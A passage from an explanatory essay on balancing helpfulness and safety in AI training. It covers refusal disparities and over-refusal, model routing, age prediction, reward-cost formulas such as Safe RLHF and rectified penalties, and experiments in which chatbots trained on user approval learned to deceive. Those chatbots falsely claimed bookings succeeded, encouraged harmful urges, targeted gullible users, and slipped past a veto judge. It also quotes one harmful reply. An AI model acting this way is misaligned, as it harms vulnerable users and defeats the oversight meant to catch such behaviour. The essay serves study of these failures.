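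A refusal can depend on who seems to be asking. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered a survey about abortion in the role of 627 people. It refused at least once in three attempts for 61% of the personas without a high school education, but for only 4% of those with some college. The rate was 60% for ages 15 to 18 and 7% for ages 19 to 24. These gaps overlap because most people under 18 haven't finished high school. The rate was also 43% for very religious personas, compared with 8% for somewhat religious ones. The other models in the study never refused, so this was a defect of one model, but the overall refusal rate of 17% would not have revealed it.

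### Alternatives to blocking

Since many false alarms are unavoidable, companies have tried to reduce the harm each one does. The simplest way is to give partial help instead of refusing outright, as OpenAI's safe-completions do. Users prefer this to other ways of being turned down, and *Let Them Down Easy!* adds that direct refusals consistently drew the worst reactions.

Explanations help too, though not enough to make people like being refused. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants who got these explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than those who got made-up answers instead of refusals. Similarly, in Kireyev's data on one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals cut the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6 points. Developers have changed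 how their models refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds apologies in 94% of GPT-4o's refusals but only 4% of GPT-5.3's.

Another approach is to route sensitive messages to a different model, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch to a more careful model when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reposted in Willison, 2025). The switch applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier presented the system as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Emotional conversations are far more common than acute distress, so the wider rule was bound to affect many more people who were in no danger.

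Many subscribers were furious. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their tolerance for risk. Subscribers couldn't turn the routing off, and it wasn't very clear when it happened. These are reasonable objections to how OpenAI introduced the system, but they don't establish that the replacement answers were worse. Turley's statement contained no figures on whether the switch helped people in distress or how often it misfired, so we can't tell from the subscribers' anger or the company's good intentions whether the routing was worthwhile.

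Anthropic made a similar mistake with Fable 5. It notified users when the biology and cybersecurity filters switched models, but not when a third safeguard made the model less effective at helping develop frontier language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and, according to Willison, promised to make every such switch visible. Secrecy also makes user feedback unreliable, because a user who doesn't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer will rate it as ordinary bad work and can't report a false alarm.

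Companies can also set different rules for different ages, so that protections for teenagers don't restrict adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every minor it could detect into ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

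An age predictor is another classifier with the same base-rate problem. Suppose a tenth of accounts belong to teenagers, and the predictor catches 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. A third of the accounts it restricts would then belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were given teen restrictions and saw proving their age as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults can have the restrictions removed by verifying their age. Verification is a burden on these users, but it gives OpenAI fairly solid evidence that the classifier was wrong, which a thumbs-down can't.

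Correctly identifying a teenager doesn't guarantee that the protections work. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after the teen version launched. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that some guardrails worked but the alerts meant to warn parents did not. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and her linked parent account received no alert. Other testers went as long as an hour without triggering one. These trials are too few to give a miss rate, but such explicit conversations should have been among the easiest to catch. OpenAI could lower the alert threshold, but more parents would then receive false alarms, each of which could expose something their child said in private.

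## How can one training run serve both a reward model and a safety model?

A filter stops a bad answer only after the model has written it. Developers want a model that rarely writes one, so they also use safety scores during training. But the training algorithm needs a single number for each answer, so developers have to combine a score for pleasing people with a score for avoiding harm. The choice of formula can change which answer ranks higher, even when both scores for each answer stay the same.

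The safety score often comes from a cost model, which developers train on judgments of harm, much as they train a reward model on judgments of quality. A higher cost means a more harmful answer.

### Adding the scores together

The simplest formula is a weighted sum, *R* − λ*C*, where *R* is the reward and *C* is the cost, a measure of harm. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much reward an answer loses for each unit of cost. The table applies the formula to made-up scores for the three possible replies to the user who wants praise for stopping her medicine.

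| Answer | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm endorsement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.10 | −3.90 |
| Honest help | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The endorsement has 0.3 more reward than the honest help but 0.7 more cost, so it scores highest only if λ is below about 0.43. The honest help scores highest from there up to λ = 5. Above that, even the honest help's small cost is weighted so heavily that the refusal scores highest.

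In a real training run, these boundaries differ from prompt to prompt and nobody knows them in advance. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting model's. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a method that adjusts the weight during training. Another developer couldn't simply copy these weights, because the right weight depends on the scales of the two scores.

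A fixed weight can also stop working when the rest of the reward changes. Suppose the developer sets λ = 1, so the honest help beats the endorsement by 0.50 to 0.10. A product team then adds a score for user approval, with weight *w*, which is 1.0 for the endorsement, 0.3 for the honest help and 0 for the refusal. The endorsement now totals 0.1 + *w* and the honest help 0.5 + 0.3*w*. Once *w* exceeds about 0.57, the endorsement wins again, even though the cost model and its weight haven't changed. To prevent this, the developer would have to raise λ above 0.43 + *w*. OpenAI added a reward of this kind, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

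### Scoring answers against written rules

A single harm score gives developers little control over what the model does instead of causing harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an OpenAI method that replaces it with many small scores:

total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + …

Most of the φ terms estimate the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, for example that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's values. A language model makes each estimate by answering yes or no. The developers then generate sample answers whose correct ranking follows from the written policy, and fit the weights so that the total reward ranks them in that order. When the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal has to score higher than a judgmental one, which has to score higher than an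 answer that complies.

The researchers compared the models by F1 score, which combines safety and usefulness and falls if either is poor. The rule-based model scored 97.1. A model trained on human safety judgments scored 91.7, below the 95.8 of a model trained only to be helpful. The model trained on human judgments was about as safe as the rule-based one but refused many more harmless requests.

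The method needs a capable grader. When the researchers checked graders of four sizes against hand-labeled answers, the smallest judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. The rules, like a filter, also miss any harm they don't cover. In these experiments they covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

Even a well-chosen rule adds only one term to the total reward, and other terms can outweigh it. Suppose a rule against encouraging people to stop a prescribed medicine takes 0.5 off the endorsement's reward, leaving it at 0.4, behind the honest help at 0.6. Adding the approval score from before would put the endorsement back in front once *w* exceeded about 0.29. The fitted weights guarantee the right order only for the reward they were fitted to, so the developers would need to refit them whenever they added another reward.

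### Letting safety override the reward

Developers can avoid this problem with a formula in which no amount of reward makes up for serious harm. Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for *Llama 2* (2023), its openly released chatbot model, and used the safety score in place of the helpfulness score when the safety score fell below a set threshold.

In a made-up version of such a switch, an answer keeps its full reward if its cost is at most 0.5 and gets a negative score otherwise. The endorsement then loses, however much users like it. But an answer with a reward of 0.85 and a cost of 0.49 would beat the honest help, so training favors the most pleasing answers that stay just inside the limit. A tiny error in the estimated cost can also decide whether such an answer keeps its full reward or gets a negative score.

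OpenAI's safe-completion method multiplies the scores, so it has no such line. Yuan and colleagues define the reward as *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully compliant answer has *s* = 1, a severe violation has *s* = 0, and minor violations fall in between. If we treat safety as 1 minus the cost in the medicine example, the endorsement gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the honest help gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the refusal gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

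An answer gets a high helpfulness score if it does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying goals in another way, such as by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting safe alternatives. A refusal that told the user whom to call about her medicine could therefore score well above 0.10. This rewards good refusals, which a formula that only penalizes harm doesn't do.

When a developer multiplies helpfulness by safety, the influence of user approval depends on whether the approval score is added before or after multiplying. If the developer adds it to helpfulness before multiplying, the endorsement scores (0.9 + *w*) × 0.2 and the honest help scores (0.6 + 0.3*w*) × 0.9, so the honest help wins at any positive weight. If the developer adds it after multiplying, the endorsement wins once *w* exceeds about 0.51. An outsider who knows only that a company multiplies helpfulness by safety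 can't tell which method it uses.

Multiplication also can't correct a safety score that doesn't reflect the harm. If the safety policy doesn't cover flattery or medical decisions, all three answers get *s* = 1, and the endorsement wins by 0.9 to 0.6.

### Setting a limit on harm

With a weighted sum, the developer sets the penalty for harm and learns only after training how much harm remains. In Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, the developer instead sets a limit on harm, and the training process adjusts the penalty to meet that limit.

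Dai and colleagues train their cost model to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. Ideally, training would then maximize the average reward while keeping *C* ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give to any prompt. That is impractical because a model can give a vast number of answers, only a few of which are sampled during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that many methods therefore limit the average cost instead.

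Safe RLHF maximizes the average reward, *J*_R, while keeping *J*_C ≤ 0, where *J*_C is the average cost plus a margin *d*. A larger *d* makes the requirement stricter.

Ordinary training can't handle a condition like this directly, so Dai and colleagues use a standard technique, the Lagrangian method, to turn it into a penalty. They look for the model that minimizes the following quantity when λ takes whatever value (zero or more) makes the quantity largest:

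−*J*_R + λ*J*_C

If a model breaks the limit, *J*_C is positive, and raising λ increases the penalty without bound. If a model respects the limit, *J*_C is zero or negative, so the penalty is largest at λ = 0, where it is zero. The best model under this rule is therefore the one with the highest average reward among those that respect the limit.

Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first adjusts the language model to raise *R* − λ*C* at the current λ. Then it measures the average *C* of the new answers and adjusts λ. In the simplest version, it adds a small multiple of *J*_C to λ and never lets λ fall below zero. The penalty on harm therefore increases while the model is over the limit and decreases while it is under.

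Suppose every user sends the message about the medicine, the costs are those in the table, and the developer limits the average cost to 0.3. If λ starts at 0.2, the model learns to endorse, the average cost climbs toward 0.8, and λ rises. Once λ passes 0.43, the honest help scores higher, the average cost drops toward 0.1, and λ falls. λ settles at about 0.43, where the two answers score equally and the model can mix them. A mix of about 29% endorsements and 71% honest help brings the average cost to the limit, since 0.29 × 0.8 + 0.71 × 0.1 is about 0.3.

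This method handles a new approval score much better than a fixed weight does. As the team increases *w*, training raises λ to 0.43 + *w*, and the share of endorsements stays at 29%. But this works only as long as the cost model detects the harm. And 29% is still a lot, because a model that maximizes reward under an average limit will cause as much harm as the limit allows if harmful answers earn more reward.

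Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53% of their test prompts. After the third round, human raters found harmful answers to only 2.5%. On the Elo scale used to rank chess players, human comparisons also put the final model far ahead of the original, by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The adjustable weight doesn't account for all of the improvement, because before the second and third rounds the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data.

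### When safe answers offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost has another weakness, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". Suppose a model answers two prompts with costs of −0.4 and +0.4, where a cost above zero means the answer is harmful. The average is zero, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is harmful. The extra safety of the first answer does nothing for the person who receives the second.

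The model can even meet the average limit while refusing too much and causing too much harm, because needless caution on one prompt offsets a harmful answer to another. If it replaces an acceptable answer with a refusal and the cost falls from −0.4 to −0.8, the limit now permits a cost of +0.8 on the other prompt.

Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer. This follows from the formula, because a model within the limit incurs no penalty and λ does not rise.

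Their remedy replaces each cost with max(*C*, 0) before averaging, an operation called rectification. Safe answers now count as zero however safe they are. The costs of −0.4 and +0.4 become 0 and 0.4, the average becomes 0.2, and the penalty applies until the harmful answer improves. During training, the algorithm rewards safe answers only for helpfulness and applies the cost penalty only to unsafe ones. The weight on that penalty can rise to a maximum the developer sets, but it can never fall.

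The table compares this method with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains the model on safety preferences and helpfulness preferences one after the other.

| Starting model | Training method | Change in average reward | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 91% | 51% |
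| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified penalty | +1.01 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | – | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified penalty | +0.16 | 91% | 69% |

The rectified penalty produced more safe answers than the alternatives in every comparison, without lowering the average reward. The cost model's figures may overstate its safety, because the same cost model was used in training. GPT-4, a more independent judge, still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe, so rectification clearly doesn't achieve the original goal of making every answer safe. The gap between the last two columns doesn't measure how many unsafe answers the cost model missed, because GPT-4 mostly judged answers to different prompts.

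Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use rectification, but they apply it to the average cost. Their penalty is a fixed weight times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't, so they don't need to keep adjusting λ. They prove that if the reward never exceeds *R*_max and the weight is at least *R*_max/ε, the best model under this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε. If the highest possible reward is 1, a weight of 20 keeps the excess to at most 0.05. However, the pair of answers with costs of −0.4 and +0.4 would incur no penalty. They chose to penalize the average because they expect training on the worst individual answers to be brittle.

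### Limits that allow for uncertainty and rare disasters

A developer can only estimate a model's average harmfulness score from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore set aside some of the data for a final safety test. The test computes an upper bound that the true average is unlikely to exceed. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns no model and reports "No Solution Found".

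Suppose 100 test answers have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. With 95% confidence, the true average is below about +0.07, so the model fails if the limit is zero. If 400 answers gave the same figures, the bound would be about −0.02 and the model would pass. The method also uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of cost during training to make a pass more likely.

In 30 trials that allowed a 10% chance of failure, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. In single runs at five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it rated the new method's more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%.

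The guarantee is useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, but it covers only the average cost. A model whose answers alternated between costs of −0.5 and +0.4 would pass with a few hundred test answers, even though half its answers were harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts the developers tested, which is doubtful once people start looking for ways around the safety training.

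Some of the worst outcomes are too rare to affect an average much. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole range of harm scores, called costs, with that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. It starts from a strict standard called first-order stochastic dominance. If we sort both models' answers from least to most harmful, the trained model's answer at each position must have a cost no higher than the reference model's.

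Suppose the reference model's four answers have harm scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the trained model's have scores of −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.9. The average has fallen from 0.25 to about −0.08, which would be progress under a limit on the average. But the score of the most harmful answer has risen from 0.4 to 0.9, so the trained model doesn't meet the strict standard.

The formula used in training is weaker. It counts any deterioration as zero, averages the improvements across the list, and requires the average to reach a minimum. In the example, the improvements are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.45. If the minimum were 0.4, the model would pass despite its terrible fourth answer. The researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't certify dominance. They also offer a version that gives more weight to the harmful end of the list. With all the weight on the worst quarter, this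 model would score zero and fail.

In their experiments, the method gave less harmful answers than Safe RLHF while remaining competitive in helpfulness. It kept its safety advantage on HarmBench, whose harmful requests differ from those in training. But the standard is relative to the reference model, so a developer who starts from a harmful one could meet the standard with a model that is only somewhat less harmful.

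### Changing the balance after training

Every method so far fixes the balance between helpfulness and safety during training, so changing it means training again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses it to generate several answers to each prompt. The system then shows the user the answer with the highest *R* − λ*C*.

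To choose λ, the researchers collect sample answers to a small set of prompts and estimate the average cost at different values of λ. They prove that the average cost can't rise as λ rises, so they can find the right value by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. For a version of Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, while larger ones met it but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. This method was the best of those that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF achieved the best balance overall. Because the limit is again an average, safety compensation remains possible.

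Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, instead adjust the model's internal parameters. They train one copy of a model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, then subtract the second copy's parameters from the first's. The difference is a "preference vector" for helpfulness. They make one for harmlessness in the same way and add both to the original model:

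new model = original model + η₁ × helpfulness vector + η₂ × harmlessness vector

Anyone with access to the parameters can change the two η values in seconds without retraining. With both set to 1, two Llama models were more helpful but less harmless than the versions trained with Safe RLHF. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness, compared with 1.58 and 5.44 under Safe RLHF. Mistral 7B scored higher on both measures with the new method than with Safe RLHF, although GPT-4o rated the new method's answers as less harmless.

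A hospital and a fiction-writing app could use this method to set different balances for the same model. A product team could also use it to lower the harmlessness setting whenever a test showed that users preferred the result. Training a limit into the model makes such a change slower and more expensive, which may be an advantage.

### How much of the trade-off is real?

The experiments show that models can improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness, though researchers often describe these as competing goals. The final Safe RLHF model was better than Alpaca-7B on both, and the rectified penalty made both of its starting models safer without reducing their average reward. The starting models were small and often gave harmful answers, so they had plenty of room to improve. A model has to sacrifice one quality for the other only when it can't improve on both, and comparisons between finished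 models suggest that this does happen. SACPO gained the most reward on Llama 3.2 3B but left nearly half the answers unsafe, and the preference vectors made the Llama models more helpful but somewhat less harmless.

Automated judges can obscure the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the experiment that selected among several answers, GPT-4o mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from the specialized reward and cost models. GPT-4o mini also gave similar ratings to answers chosen with no safety weight and those chosen with a large one. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it merges the two qualities into a general impression of answer quality. That is plausible, but the specialized models might also exaggerate differences that a reader would barely notice.

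Some of the apparent trade-off comes from poor labels. When Dai and colleagues asked annotators for one overall preference, the annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time. When annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. A model trained on the single preference became more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness than one trained with Safe RLHF.

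Vague instructions to annotators also cause problems. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. They warn that without precise instructions, annotators rely on their own biases, and the trained model may become too cautious or judgmental as a result.

Cost models can add their own errors. Pandit and colleagues argue that training on comparisons makes the model score some safe answers as harmful. Ranking five harmless answers yields ten comparisons, and each one raises the cost of the slightly less safe answer. These comparisons can outweigh the five labels that mark the answers as safe. In one case, the Safe RLHF cost model gave a score of 0.80, well into the unsafe range, to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

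The researchers also had experts review 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. The experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model had accepted only 94. Dai and colleagues had reported about 86% accuracy for the same kind of cost model on their own data, so the difference may partly reflect the new prompts and a different standard of harm. Pandit and colleagues trained their replacement on labels of safe or unsafe. In 1,172 comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the Safe RLHF one on harmlessness 59% of the time and on helpfulness 54% of the time, with ties counted as half. But the researchers also changed the penalty formula, so better labels may not explain the whole gain.

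An error like the locksmith one can create a false trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Suppose an overcautious cost model gives the honest help about the medicine a cost of 0.6 instead of 0.1. Under the weighted sum, the endorsement then wins at any λ below 1 and the refusal wins at any λ above 1. No weight makes the honest help win. A developer who tried different weights would get either a reckless model or a useless one, and might conclude that safety and helpfulness are incompatible when the problem is one bad score.

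Safety data that teach only refusal have a similar effect, because they leave out the answers between full compliance and refusal. The best evidence is a controlled test in which Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other learned to give safe-completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where they gained the most, more than one point on a four-point scale.

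That gain depends partly on the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. A person who wanted to cause harm might consider both useless. The human evaluation is more convincing, because the reviewers used their own judgment without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

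The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less serious. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, with the older o3 on 620 prompts related to biological weapons. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 15% posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 43% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the training method than the controlled test, which showed a similar shift toward milder failures.

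Better labels and a wider choice of answers can't remove the conflict when a user wants the harm itself, as the would-be serial killer does, or wants only praise for stopping her medicine. Most of the academic experiments don't measure how strong that second conflict is, because their reward models learned from paid annotators' judgments of helpfulness rather than from users' ratings of answers about their own lives.

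## What does a model learn when it is trained on user approval under a safety filter?

When developers train a model on users' ratings, the model gets no reward for anything users don't notice or value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes mathematically what can happen to the qualities such a measure leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a proxy score that depends on only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can eventually raise one only by lowering another, and lowering an attribute outside the proxy does not reduce the score. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

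The main example is a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space.

Suppose the feed starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7 on four attributes, for a total of 16, and the company optimizes only the first two, revenue and engagement quality. Its proxy is the sum of those two scores. As the system shifts resources toward them, the total rises to a peak of 20, when every attribute is at 5. A company that checked only at this point would conclude that its proxy worked well. But the proxy is only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until the first two attributes reach about 7.1 each and the others reach zero. The proxy is then at its maximum of 14.1, but the total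 is also 14.1, lower than when the company started.

The loss in this example is small because no score can fall below zero. The main theorem applies when an omitted attribute can fall much further. In those cases, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy for long enough can make the person worse off by any amount. The theorem also assumes that states of the world too far in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to what it uses up.

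Real training may stop long before that point, and the theorem doesn't predict when the decline will begin. But it does suggest that a safety filter protects the qualities it measures, while those that neither the filter nor the users detect can still get worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them all. Or the person could keep updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

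### Training a chatbot on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10.

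The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and those like the second less likely. Then they collected new conversations with it and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from individual good and bad examples, so it needs neither paired comparisons nor a separate reward model.

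The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | Encourage it and stop mentioning the consequences |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
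| Action advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking or neglecting medication | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to go ahead |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, which is approval that a system can win by harmful means such as deceiving the user. Before training, the chatbot behaved well in most settings, though it already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings," and advised her to watch the inventory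 so that nobody would notice.

The researchers were surprised by how quickly this happened, because the training method can only reinforce replies the chatbot happens to produce and doesn't search for new strategies. A slightly more permissive reply gets a slightly better rating and becomes more common, so the next round of training starts with a more permissive chatbot.

The learned behavior also carried over to other situations. A chatbot trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behavior when they trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small Llama model.

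### Harm to a small group of users

Most people who ask a therapist for help with gambling presumably don't want encouragement to gamble. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rated sensible advice highly, but the rest, the "gameable" users, still rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could also see notes on each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

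Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while responding appropriately to everyone else. Giving all users the same kind of answer would lose approval from one group, because the 98% dislike such encouragement and the 2% dislike honest advice. Training for approval therefore rewards the chatbot for using any clue that separates the groups, since it can then please both.

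This makes the harm hard to find. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. If the chatbot harmed every gameable user and nobody else, 98% of its conversations would still be fine, but in a product with a million conversations, the other 2% would be 20,000 harmful conversations.

Removing words like "gullible" from the notes doesn't solve the problem. In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in the user's favorite color. Gameable users had a lucky red armband, for example, while the others kept a blue stress ball at work. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes described character. The researchers had suspected that a safety-trained model might take extra care with someone it knew to be gullible, and the notes about color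 didn't describe anyone as gullible.

The researchers also removed the notes. When the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups in conversations with one exchange but succeeded in those with two. When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how users responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of those conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users, so its mistakes harmed people who would never have rewarded such behavior. These experiments don't show that such subtle clues would be enough to identify gameable users if they made up only 2% of all users.

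### Why safety data improved test scores more than behavior

To keep teaching the model about safety while it learned from users, Williams and colleagues mixed two public collections of safety preferences into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Adding safety data improved the models' scores on standard tests, although the models still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy conversations. One of these tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests a different one. Another checks whether a model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to have written it. A third measures how often a model completes unfinished sentences with toxic language. Approval training often had no effect on these scores, even when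 every user was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

A likely reason is that the tests and the safety data don't resemble the conversations in which the harm occurs. A quiz question contains no notes about a dependent user who wants permission to relapse. The model can learn one behavior for ordinary safety prompts and another for users like this, without any example that forces it to reconcile the two. A company that relied on the test scores would think the safeguard had worked.

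*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the therapy and political settings and found that safety training can help or hurt, depending on the setting's design. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked in one product will work in another.

### What a veto leaves behind

The second safeguard resembles the safety filter in a live product, except that it acts on the training data. Before each round of training, GPT-4o mini judged the conversations and vetoed the harmful ones, so a harmful reply could not count as a good example however much the user liked it. The researchers tried four versions:

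- a general instruction to identify harmful behavior
- a longer set of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with vetoed replies added to the bad examples instead of discarded

The vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly the best. Combining the 5-point scale with using vetoed replies as bad examples didn't produce a larger improvement.

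In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. It might ask whether someone wanted to visit New York in such weather. This gets around the failed tool without a false statement, and it is arguably harder for the company to detect, because a traveler will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist but may never learn why the chatbot raised doubts about the trip. The researchers showed the judge model the failed booking attempt and explicitly told it that hiding errors was deceptive, but it still let many of these replies through.

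In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could learn to behave harmfully despite the veto, so that the judge had to veto a large share of its new conversations. Failure to detect harm doesn't explain this, because the veto removed most of the harmful conversations and the ones left for training were much less harmful. Williams and colleagues attribute the result to the borderline cases that passed the veto.

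Suppose the user who wants praise for stopping her medicine could get one of three replies. An honest, helpful reply has a harm score of 0.1 and a user rating of 5. A sympathetic reply that plays down the danger has a harm score of 0.4 and a rating of 7. A warm endorsement has a harm score of 0.8 and a rating of 9. A safety filter with a harm cutoff of 0.5 removes the endorsement. The sympathetic reply is then the top-rated example left, so training makes replies like it more common.

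In the next round, the chatbot's replies vary around this new starting point, and some fall above the limit. The veto discards those replies, but this doesn't teach the chatbot to avoid them. Users still prefer the more permissive of the remaining replies, so the chatbot can drift past the limit even though no reply above it enters the training data.

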